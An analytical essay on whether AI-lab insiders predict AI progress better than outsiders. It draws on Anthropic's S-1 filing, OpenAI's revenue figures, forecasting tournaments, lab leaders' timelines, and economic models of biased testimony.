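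So outsiders had quite accurate figures for what Anthropic was spending and earning at the time, but a very poor figure for what it had promised to spend later. The accurate figures probably came from people who had seen company documents, so they aren't purely outside estimates. Even so, we should expect outsiders to know more about current spending than about future commitments, because chips that are already running use electricity and show up in someone's sales figures, while a contract for 2029 leaves hardly any trace until one of the parties discloses it.

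Anthropic had confidentially sent a draft S-1 to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June, nearly five months before it published one. The draft will have changed a lot, but the company's lawyers, bankers and finance staff could follow the numbers as they came in. Figures from the draft surfaced on 20 October, shortly before publication, including compute costs that could reach $750 billion, as Parekh (2026) wrote the next day in *AI: Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill*.

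Even readers of Anthropic's S-1 disagreed about its total compute commitments. Forlini estimated $542–567 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, got as much as $750 billion by including deals to lease chips, and Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion. The October version left the overall figure blank. Anthropic filled it in on 2 November, in the same amendment in which it warned of dramatically accelerated research, and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later.

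### What the commitments reveal

The final amendment also included a timetable, which EconoTimes summarises. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest, about half of the total, falls between 2031 and 2045.

This lets outsiders make a forecast that only insiders could have made before. In the second quarter, Anthropic's compute spending was running at about $22 billion a year. If most of the $70.7 billion is for compute, the company will spend about three times as much over the next year, even without buying more at short notice. It could still receive some chips late or sublet capacity it doesn't need. But outsiders can now be much more confident about Anthropic's compute in 2027 than about which models it will release next month.

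Revenue is less certain, even for insiders, because Anthropic's managers know their contracts and prices but have to guess how much people will use Claude. Most of the company's revenue comes from business customers who pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave at short notice. Anthropic must still pay much of its compute bill however little compute it uses. Kahn reports that at the end of June customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future business, around 1% of what Anthropic has promised its suppliers and landlords. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the company had reportedly projected $10.9 billion of revenue and $559 million of operating profit for the second quarter. Actual revenue was 6% higher, at $11.6 billion, and operating profit was 74% higher, at $974 million.

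Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice what it owes over the following year, so it isn't about to run out of money. It is trying to depend less on its competitors and on expensive short-term compute by leasing dedicated data centres through a programme called Anthropic Direct. It is counting on growth to cover the payments due after 2030, and its executives have no private information about what customers will want by then.

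### OpenAI's extra $20 billion

In September 2026 the press widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $70 billion. Annualised revenue is usually revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year, though Augment notes that companies define it differently. In October, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the $70 billion included an upward adjustment to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the annualised figure was about $50 billion by the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI described itself as "rapidly growing".

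Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon sell access to the labs' models, and the labs record those sales differently. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Claude, Anthropic records $100 of revenue, then counts the cloud company's share and the cost of the compute as expenses. Before 2026, when Microsoft sold $100 of access to an OpenAI model, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share, or $20, and didn't pay for the compute. Epoch AI says OpenAI has received no share of these sales since a renegotiation in April 2026.

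Partner sales would have to be about $20 billion a year to explain the whole $20 billion difference if OpenAI received nothing from them, or $25 billion if it still received a fifth. It isn't clear which partners the $70 billion figure included.

The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) later gave outsiders another way to check. It put OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, an average rate of $40 billion a year. To finish the quarter at an annual rate of $70 billion with that average, OpenAI would have had to grow about 3.5-fold in three months. Finishing at $50 billion would have taken growth of around 60%, which is still very fast but much easier to believe.

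OpenAI's finance staff could have explained the discrepancy immediately. Its researchers may well have learned about it from the news, because employees don't necessarily know how their company defines a number in a headline. The number leaked in September was probably accurate under the definition used, but it reached the public without that definition.

The $70 billion figure was a misleading measure of OpenAI's own income, but it was better than the corrected $50 billion for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, which counts partner sales in full, comes to $68 billion a year. That is roughly level with OpenAI's $70 billion, although Anthropic was growing and its annual rate was probably higher by the end of September. If OpenAI's figure is $50 billion instead, Anthropic appears to be more than a third ahead. People who compared the two companies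 in September were using similar definitions without knowing it. Those who switched to the corrected figure in October made the comparison worse unless they also adjusted Anthropic's revenue.

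## Have insiders forecast AI progress better than outsiders?

Most forecasters expected lower revenue, however OpenAI counts its sales. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies' third-quarter revenue was $108 billion annualised, even using the lower figure for OpenAI.

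In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI forecasting, scores this and other forecasts against 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. He finds that company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, but only slightly.

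| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

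FrontierMath has problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. The 80% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. Todd predicted higher scores than most forecasters on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, but those predictions were still far too low.

He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On a steady logarithmic trend, a score takes about as long to rise from 10% to 20% as from 2% to 4%, but he had expected it to rise from 10% to only about 12% in that time.

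Todd chose the forecasts himself rather than sampling them at random. He started with numbers from an article he had published in March 2025 and questions he had answered that August for a forecasting panel, then added some well-known forecasts by other people. Critics had accused him of falling for company hype in the article, so he had a reason to welcome evidence that AI was underhyped. But he reports his own misses, and the errors on mathematics and coding are so large that a different selection would probably have given a similar result. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

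Todd's rule of thumb is that anyone who assumed that what company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. The leaders were therefore useful guides to what was coming, but a year's delay can still ruin a plan that depends on the promised product.

### What company leaders predicted

In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* marks the forecast false in the relevant sense, because the number of lines AI writes is a poor measure of its contribution. But *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, an essay by a sceptic, quotes Amodei as saying that the prediction was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When pressed, he said it was true "on many teams, not uniformly, everywhere".

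This may have been spin, but Amodei may also have generalised too readily from his own company where, unlike most programmers, he was surrounded by people who used AI to write code all day. By August 2026, Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems, so the prediction came roughly true for Anthropic within the 18 months that Todd's rule allows.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks some of the most prominent public predictions about AI. By August it had graded five and marked four as missed, including Amodei's. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, had expected AI to be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The fourth miss was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. The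 site graded this forecast by the number of radiologists in America, which rose, but Hinton's claim was mainly about the software's performance. The one correct forecast came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher outside the labs, who had bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

We can't tell from lists like these how accurate a leader usually is, because the lists collect striking predictions. As Taylor points out, people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect the most from AI.

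Some bold predictions also look much more accurate now than they did at the time. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, including mathematics, biology, computer science and engineering, by late 2026 or early 2027. This has happened in mathematics, at least.

### Tournaments and surveys

Academic experts were furthest off on mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences, the median date for AI solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize, was about 2054. OpenAI solved one 21 months after the survey. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He credits Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people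 who saw such progress coming. But Schmidt had left Google years before, and publishing at a conference doesn't give a researcher access to a lab's plans, so these forecasts are weak evidence about how well insiders predict progress.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had a more careful design. Over four months of 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive reasoning. Forecasters made their last changes on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

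The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four of the 38 were about AI, including three about language-model benchmark scores. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
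|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by much more. But across all subjects, experts answering questions in their own field were no more accurate than superforecasters. On climate technology, for instance, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters and were further from the truth. They predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

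The tournament also had very few AI specialists. Only five estimated the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any mental task, would exist by 2030. Their median was 9%, compared with 1% for superforecasters. The published results don't separate lab employees from other AI experts.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing insiders with outsiders. It reports the first three of the panel's regular surveys, which began in June 2025. The panel has 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists and 76 people who work in the AI industry), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Forecasters earn more if their answers are accurate.

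Industry staff's forecasts didn't stand out from those of other experts. Murphy and colleagues compared the four expert groups in pairs on every question with a clear link to AI progress. They found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20. As a group, the experts underestimated how fast AI would progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 75% by 2030, a level AI passed in 2026, and they gave AI only a 20% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. If industry staff had known how fast AI was about to improve at mathematics, their forecasts should have been noticeably higher than the economists'.

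However, "industry" includes many people who aren't insiders as defined here. Only 20 of the 76 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia makes chips rather than frontier models. A real advantage among perhaps 15 lab employees could easily be hidden in the group's median. People at leading AI labs were also less likely to respond, making up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the lab staff who did answer, but weighting can't show whether those who didn't would have answered differently.

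These forecasts were much more cautious than the leaders' public claims. On average, the experts gave a 23% chance to the panel's "rapid" scenario for 2030, the closest of its three scenarios to those claims. They gave 28% to a "slow" scenario in which AI hardly improved. One expert described Amodei's prediction about code as "a fantastic dud".

Superforecasters have since moved toward the experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. A 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and an 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, halving the gap between them.

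Outsiders did quite well in another survey. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, had recruited them mainly through posts on X and its monthly newsletter. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on several benchmarks:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
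|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The revenue forecast was the worst, though the survey gave people an out-of-date starting figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI calculates that with the correct figure, even people who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only about $19 billion. Some insiders had an advantage on this question, since a lab's finance staff would have known its current revenue and had some idea which contracts were coming.

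### Knowing more or just expecting more

When progress is fast, anyone who expected fast progress scores well. An investor who believed everything Amodei said and an engineer who had studied Anthropic's training runs might have made the same forecast in 2025, and Todd's method would give them the same score. Both would score poorly in a slow period, just as people who expected rapid technological change did worse on the climate forecasts.

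Counting more AI questions also doesn't help much. On MATH, the experts gave the actual result 2.3 times the probability that superforecasters did (21.4 ÷ 9.3). If the four AI results were independent, we could multiply their ratios, and together they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four came out as they did largely because language models improved faster than expected. If we treat them as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 3.

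In Epoch AI's review, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts, but they were no more accurate than the others, and if anything slightly less. Over a single year, public benchmark trends seem to have mattered more for accuracy than a person's long-term view of AI.

A better test would compare insiders with outsiders who expected equally fast progress. If the insiders still did better, private information would be a plausible reason. Nobody has run this test properly, but *AI 2027* is a useful comparison. The scenario, published in April 2025, described AI automating its own research within about two years, which was close to Amodei's forecast and far from most others.

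*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reviewed the scenario in August and found that AI had progressed about 70–90% as fast as the scenario described. Under Todd's rule, something company leaders expected in six months would take six to 18, so events moved at 33–100% of the pace they predicted. The outsiders' scenario was therefore at least as accurate as the leaders' statements, and probably more so. However, it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

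This comparison is very rough. Todd's range is an impression. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors graded their own scenario, which showed the course of events they thought most likely and was faster than their median forecast. Kokotajlo also isn't a pure outsider, because he worked at OpenAI until 2024. Still, he had no access to the company's unreleased models in 2025, and most of his co-authors had never worked at a frontier lab.

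Two forecasts of the time horizon allow a narrower comparison. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that by the middle of 2026 models would be able to work by themselves for a full eight-hour day. Ryan Greenblatt, who works outside the labs, expected models to complete two-week tasks half the time around the start of 2028, with the time horizon doubling every 170 days or so. Counting two weeks as 80 working hours and going back 18 months, we get

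80 ÷ 2^(549 ÷ 170) ≈ 8.5 hours

for the middle of 2026. The insider and the outsider had made practically the same forecast. METR's latest figures, 27 hours in November and a doubling every 3.6 months, imply about 11 hours in the middle of the year, so both were a little low. Anyone could have seen the trend they were extending. One pair of forecasts can't settle the matter, but it's hard to find any sign here that working at Anthropic helped.

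Good outsiders do use information from insiders. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated when AI would be so good at coding that a leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than do without AI for coding. Their simplest model takes the current speedup that AI gives to coding, subtracts 1, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate:

months left = doubling time × log₂[(speedup needed − 1) ÷ (current speedup − 1)]

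Kokotajlo put the current speedup at 2, the speedup needed at 20 and the doubling time at five months. That gives about 21 months, or May 2028. Anthropic staff had reported a speedup of 4 in an April survey, and their answers implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months after correcting for how unusually good Mythos was. With those numbers, the formula gives about nine months, a year sooner. Kokotajlo discounted the staff's answers because people probably overestimate how much AI helps them and researchers he respects thought the speedup was growing more slowly.

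Kokotajlo and his co-authors agreed on much of the evidence but reached very different conclusions. Taking everything into account, Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. All three moved their forecasts earlier in a later revision, after METR's study of Anthropic.

### Same access, different dates

Lab leaders disagree even more. They don't use the same definitions, but these statements give an idea of the range.

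| Leader | When | Prediction | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2025 | 50% chance of AGI | 2028 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI "probably" developed | By January 2029 |
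| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AGI, with all human cognitive abilities | 2030 to 2035 |

Amodei and Hassabis both run frontier AI companies and can see their own unreleased models and research plans, yet their forecasts were still years apart when they appeared together at Davos in January 2026. Amodei largely stood by his earlier dates, while Hassabis gave about a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. Hassabis thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate because a computer can check the answers, whereas testing a new idea in chemistry or physics may require a slow experiment.

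Some of this gap comes from the definitions. Hassabis's requires a system with every human cognitive ability, while Amodei's requires one that beats almost everyone at almost everything. Each also has private information about his own company, but if such information puts an insider only a few months ahead of the public, it can't explain a gap of several years. They disagree mostly about how far current methods will go and how much the slow parts of science matter, which outsiders also argue about. Legg and Hassabis are a clearer example of a disagreement that private information doesn't explain, because they founded DeepMind together and presumably have much the same information.

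The leaders also disagree so much that at least some of them will turn out to be badly wrong. Someone who defers to lab leaders in 2025 still has to choose which one to trust by judging their arguments or track records. Musk's record is poor. During 2025 he said AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year and would "for sure" arrive in 2026.

### Forecasters and intelligence analysts

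Sceptics of insiders sometimes cite a comparison with intelligence analysts. In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the best forecasters in a US government tournament had done about 30% better than analysts who could read intercepts and other secret material. People have often repeated this as proof that skilled forecasters without secret information beat experts who have it.

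The study behind the claim, which Seth Goldstein and colleagues wrote up in 2015, compared two ways of pooling many people's forecasts about world events. It didn't compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, combined its volunteers' answers using an algorithm that gave more weight to the better forecasters. The intelligence agencies had a prediction market in which their own staff traded on the same questions.

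Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin re-examined this evidence in 2022 and concluded that the volunteers won partly because of the algorithm. The agencies' market seems to have had few traders, and such markets combine forecasts poorly. When the volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts.

Even a tie counts against the view that secret information is decisive, because the analysts had access to secrets while the volunteers relied on newspapers. But the analysts may have known more than their market's forecasts reflected. Their secrets were also mostly about foreign governments, whose leaders may not have decided what to do. A lab employee guessing a competitor's plans is in a similar position, but an employee who has just read the test results for their own company's next model is in a much better one.

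Superforecasters may not have the same advantage in AI. Hadshar notes that their record comes mainly from short-term questions about politics and economics, and that there is little evidence it carries over to technical subjects. Superforecasters did worse than the experts on the four AI questions in the tournament.

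## How far should insiders' interests discount what they say?

By Todd's scoring, company leaders overestimated recent AI progress only slightly, although they stood to gain more from optimism than almost anyone else he scored. That stake is a conflict of interest because it gives them a reason to say or believe something whether or not it is true. A speaker with such a conflict may lie, sincerely believe what suits them, or tell only part of the truth.

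A chief executive who expects a model to be delayed until spring might tell investors it will ship by Christmas. This is a lie, and the threat of a penalty may be enough to prevent it, because the executive knows the truth and can say it.

Penalties do much less to correct bias in what people sincerely believe. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the file on a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One person played the injured rider and the other played the defendant. They tried to agree on a settlement, and each could also earn a bonus by accurately predicting what a judge would award. Of the pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned their roles afterwards. Everyone had the same facts and a reason to be accurate, so the roles had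 probably changed how people read the file. Someone who takes a job at a lab before looking closely at the evidence about AI's future is in much the same position as the people who learned their roles first.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 is an example of partial truth. It was accurate but, in METR's view, understated the acceleration. Someone has to see the rest of the record to correct for a partial truth, because there is no false statement to catch.

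Narayanan and colleagues suspect industry leaders of deceiving themselves as well as talking in their own interest, because insiders live in a bubble and are exposed to their own hype. They cite self-driving cars as an example of a bad track record, since the industry was too optimistic about them for most of a decade. They also suggested analysing every prominent insider prediction of the past ten years. Todd's review covers only 18 months of fast progress, a period that makes optimists look more accurate, so its findings don't really contradict the record on self-driving cars.

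### Interests that pull both ways

Insiders often want AI to sound powerful and close, as people who discount their claims usually assume. But most of insiders' interests can also give them reason to make AI sound weaker or further away.

| Interest | Reason to make progress sound fast | Reason to make it sound slow |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Shares are worth more | Shareholders may sue over promises that fail |
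| Fundraising | Investors pay for growth | A small lab looks better if size has stopped mattering |
| Recruitment | Researchers want to join the leader | Cautious recruits may avoid a company that seems reckless |
| Regulation | Urgency helps win export controls and government contracts | Alarm invites new rules and triggers a company's own safety commitments |
| Rivalry | Competitors may give up or lose customers | Competitors copy what they know to be possible |
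| Reputation | Past predictions of fast progress look right | Nobody wants a name for hype, or the blame for a dangerous technology |

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). At that price, a stake of one ten-thousandth was worth $150 million, and a 1% move in the share price changed its value by $1.5 million. The company itself was selling about 956 million shares, so each extra dollar per share brought in nearly $1 billion.

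An ordinary engineer can't move the share price by talking, so owning shares gives them little reason to lie. But it may make good news about the company easier for them to believe. A chief executive's words can move the price, so a listener also has to worry about lying.

Some people with authority over a lab have no shares in it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust are financially disinterested, and the trust generally elects a majority of the board. In principle, a trustee's account of how fast research is going should be discounted less than an executive's. But trustees don't work at the lab day to day, and they depend on the executives for much of what they know. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust.

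An insider's interests also depend on the audience. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic wanted investors to see it as a fairly normal company apart from its grand mission, so it played down both the danger of its technology and what it would sacrifice for safety. Yet he finds that its core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The plan is supposed to excite investors, but a regulator might see it as a good reason to intervene, so Anthropic has an interest in describing it differently to each.

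### Sutskever and the end of scaling

Narayanan and colleagues cited Ilya Sutskever as an example of commercial bias. He praised scale at OpenAI, then played it down at Safe Superintelligence, his start-up, which had much less money.

If his new incentive was the reason, people whose employers hadn't changed should have gone on praising scale, but many didn't. Narayanan and colleagues argue that OpenAI's o1 had given every company a way to admit trouble with its next models without embarrassment, because it could say it was switching to a different kind of scaling. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, since commercial interest now explains both the old statements and the new ones equally well.

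The timing fits their reading a little better. In September 2024, when his start-up announced that it had raised $1 billion, Sutskever told Reuters that people talked about scaling but neglected to ask what they were scaling. The news reports of stalled models at the big labs didn't appear until November, so they can't have prompted him. But he had been OpenAI's chief scientist until that May and may have seen signs of trouble before any journalist did.

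Sutskever may also have formed his belief before he had a stake in it. Someone who expects the next advance to come from new ideas rather than size has a good reason to leave a better-funded lab and start a small one. In that case he had risked his career on what he was saying, which should make it more credible. His reversal was also only partial. In November he told Reuters that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever."

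Sutskever would probably have said much the same things in 2024 whether he was being honest or self-serving, so the case is poor evidence of bias. A statement that hurt his own company would have been far more informative.

### Statements against interest

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AI progress is fast. A neutral speaker says "fast" 90% of the time when it is and 30% of the time when it isn't. In 100 such situations, progress is fast in 30, and the speaker says so in 27 of them. The speaker also says "fast" in 21 of the other 70. So the speaker says "fast" 48 times and is right in 27 of them, or 56%.

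Suppose the speaker gains if people believe progress is fast, and says "fast" 99% of the time when it is and 80% of the time when it isn't. The same calculation gives 29.7 out of 85.7, or 35%, so the listener has learned very little from hearing "fast". If this speaker says "slow", however, progress is fast in only 0.3 cases out of 14.3, and the listener's belief that progress is fast falls to about 2%.

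The table adds a speaker with the opposite interest, who says "slow" 99% of the time when progress is slow and 80% of the time when it is fast.

| Speaker | Belief after "fast" | Belief after "slow" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 56% | 6% |
| Gains if people believe "fast" | 35% | 2% |
| Gains if people believe "slow" | 90% | 26% |

A statement against the speaker's own interest is stronger evidence than the same statement from a neutral speaker. American courts rely on this idea. They normally exclude second-hand testimony, but they may admit an absent person's statement if it was so damaging to that person that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

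To use the rule, a listener has to know which way the speaker's interest runs. After hearing "fast", the listener's belief should be 35% if it came from one interested speaker and 90% if it came from the other. If the listener thinks the two speakers are equally likely, it should be only 39%. Listeners are often in this last position, because most interests at a frontier lab can pull either way.

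OpenAI's admission that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed its safety standards is a fairly clear statement against interest. Dario Amodei's call in September for companies to "pace the frontier" is harder to classify. A slowdown would cost Anthropic sales, but on Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic won't slow down on its own, and a limit that binds every company would cost it much less and might protect its lead. A warning that a model is dangerous has a similar problem, because it also advertises that the model is powerful.

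### When talk is cheap

So far the speaker's habits have been fixed, but real speakers and listeners adjust to each other. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled this adjustment in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) for cheap talk, which means statements that the speaker can make without effort or penalty and the listener can't check.

In the standard example, a speaker knows a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 0 is the slowest plausible AI progress and 1 is the fastest. The speaker sends a message, and the listener uses it to estimate the number. The listener wants the estimate to be accurate, but the speaker wants it to be too high by a fixed amount, called the bias. Each one's loss grows with the square of the distance between the estimate and the one they want.

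The speaker can't credibly report exact numbers, but rough categories can be credible. If the listener believed exact numbers, a speaker with a bias of 0.1 who saw 0.5 would report 0.6. A listener who expected this would subtract 0.1, and the speaker would then add more. With the same bias, the most informative arrangement of categories has two messages, "slow" for anything below 0.3 and "fast" for anything above it. The listener estimates 0.15 after "slow" and 0.65 after "fast", the middle of each range. A speaker who sees exactly 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so either message is equally good. Speakers who see less than 0.3 prefer to say "slow" and those who see more prefer "fast", so none of them has a reason to lie.

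The message the speaker would rather not send is again the more informative one. "Slow" narrows the truth to a range of 0.3, while "fast" leaves a range of 0.7. In general, the largest number of categories is the largest whole number N for which

2 × N × (N − 1) × bias < 1

| Bias | Categories the speaker can credibly use |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, so the listener learns nothing |

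Narayanan and colleagues complain that insiders' predictions are "conveniently vague". Some of this is surely evasion, but the model suggests that a lab leader with a known bias may also have nothing to gain from being precise, because listeners would have no reason to believe the extra detail. The model assumes that the listener knows the size of the bias and that the two interact only once. A leader who makes public forecasts every year can build a reputation, and listeners may then believe more exact forecasts.

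### What insiders say and what they do

Financial markets are a good place to measure these effects because later prices show who was right. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Roni Michaely and Kent Womack, 1999) studied American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. A bank that underwrites a company's first share sale examines the company closely and finds buyers for the shares. The bank's analysts can then publish recommendations to investors. They may know the company better than other analysts do, but the bank wants to keep it as a client.

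In the month after the underwriters were first allowed to publish, their analysts issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other firms. Share prices rose by less than 3% when an underwriter recommended them and by more than 4% when someone else did, so investors were applying a discount. The discount was too small, because the shares that underwriters recommended also did worse afterwards than those recommended by other analysts. Whatever the banks had learned from examining the companies closely didn't make up for the bias from their financial interest.

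This evidence is old, and the bias may have shrunk since a 2003 settlement with regulators forced ten big banks to separate their research from their investment banking. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, both part of that settlement, underwrote Anthropic's share sale, so investors may soon have to decide how much to discount what the two banks' analysts say about the company.

Managers can also be badly wrong when they have no obvious reason to mislead anyone. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the US stock market from finance chiefs over ten years. Each forecast included a range that the finance chief was 80% sure would contain the market's return. The return fell inside the range only 36% of the time. If the errors followed a bell curve, the ranges would have had to be almost three times as wide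 to be right 80% of the time. Finance chiefs have little private information about the whole market, so this is mostly a warning about insiders who speak confidently about matters outside their own company. But Ben-David and colleagues found that finance chiefs were overconfident about their own firms' prospects too, and that firms with overconfident executives invested and borrowed more.

Executives' trades in their own company's shares are more revealing. *Are Insider Trades Informative?* (Lakonishok and Lee, 2001) examined trades by managers, directors and large shareholders of American companies from 1975 to 1995. Companies whose insiders had bought heavily outperformed those whose insiders had sold heavily by 7.8 percentage points over the next year. The gap fell to 4.8 points after adjusting for company size and how cheap the shares looked. Nearly all the useful information came from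 purchases and from smaller companies. Sales predicted nothing, presumably because people sell for many reasons, such as buying a house or not wanting all their savings in one company.

This makes the early evidence from Anthropic hard to use. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its pricing notice that existing shareholders were selling 23.6 million of the 980 million shares on offer, about 2.4%, for nearly $2 billion. The small share is weak evidence that insiders were confident, because the notice didn't name the sellers, the company and its banks may have limited how much anyone could sell, and the finance research suggests that sales mean little anyway. Now that Anthropic is public, its directors and top executives must report their trades within two business days. A large purchase by one of them would be worth noticing, although Anthropic is much larger than the companies where Lakonishok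 and Lee found most of the effect.

Labs' spending, like insiders' other actions, is more useful for detecting lies than self-deception. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments, mostly for compute, are far more expensive than talk, so they're good evidence that its leaders sincerely expect AI to keep improving and customers to keep paying. But the commitments don't show that the leaders are right, because executives who have talked themselves into a belief will also put money behind it, as the overconfident finance chiefs did.

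### Penalties, subpoenas and outside checks

A credible penalty for false statements can restore much of the information lost to a conflict of interest. Suppose fear of a lawsuit makes the speaker who gains from "fast" say it 40% of the time when it's false, instead of 80%. Hearing "fast" then raises the listener's belief from 30% to 51%, close to the 56% it would reach with a neutral speaker.

Securities filings carry penalties of this kind. American investors who lose money on a new share issue can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or was misleading because it left out a fact. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake, and so can its directors and banks unless they show that they investigated properly. That is a good reason to trust the revenue and compute figures in Anthropic's S-1 more than the same figures in an interview. Opinions get more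 protection. In a 2015 case involving Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can still mislead if the company hides that its grounds were weak.

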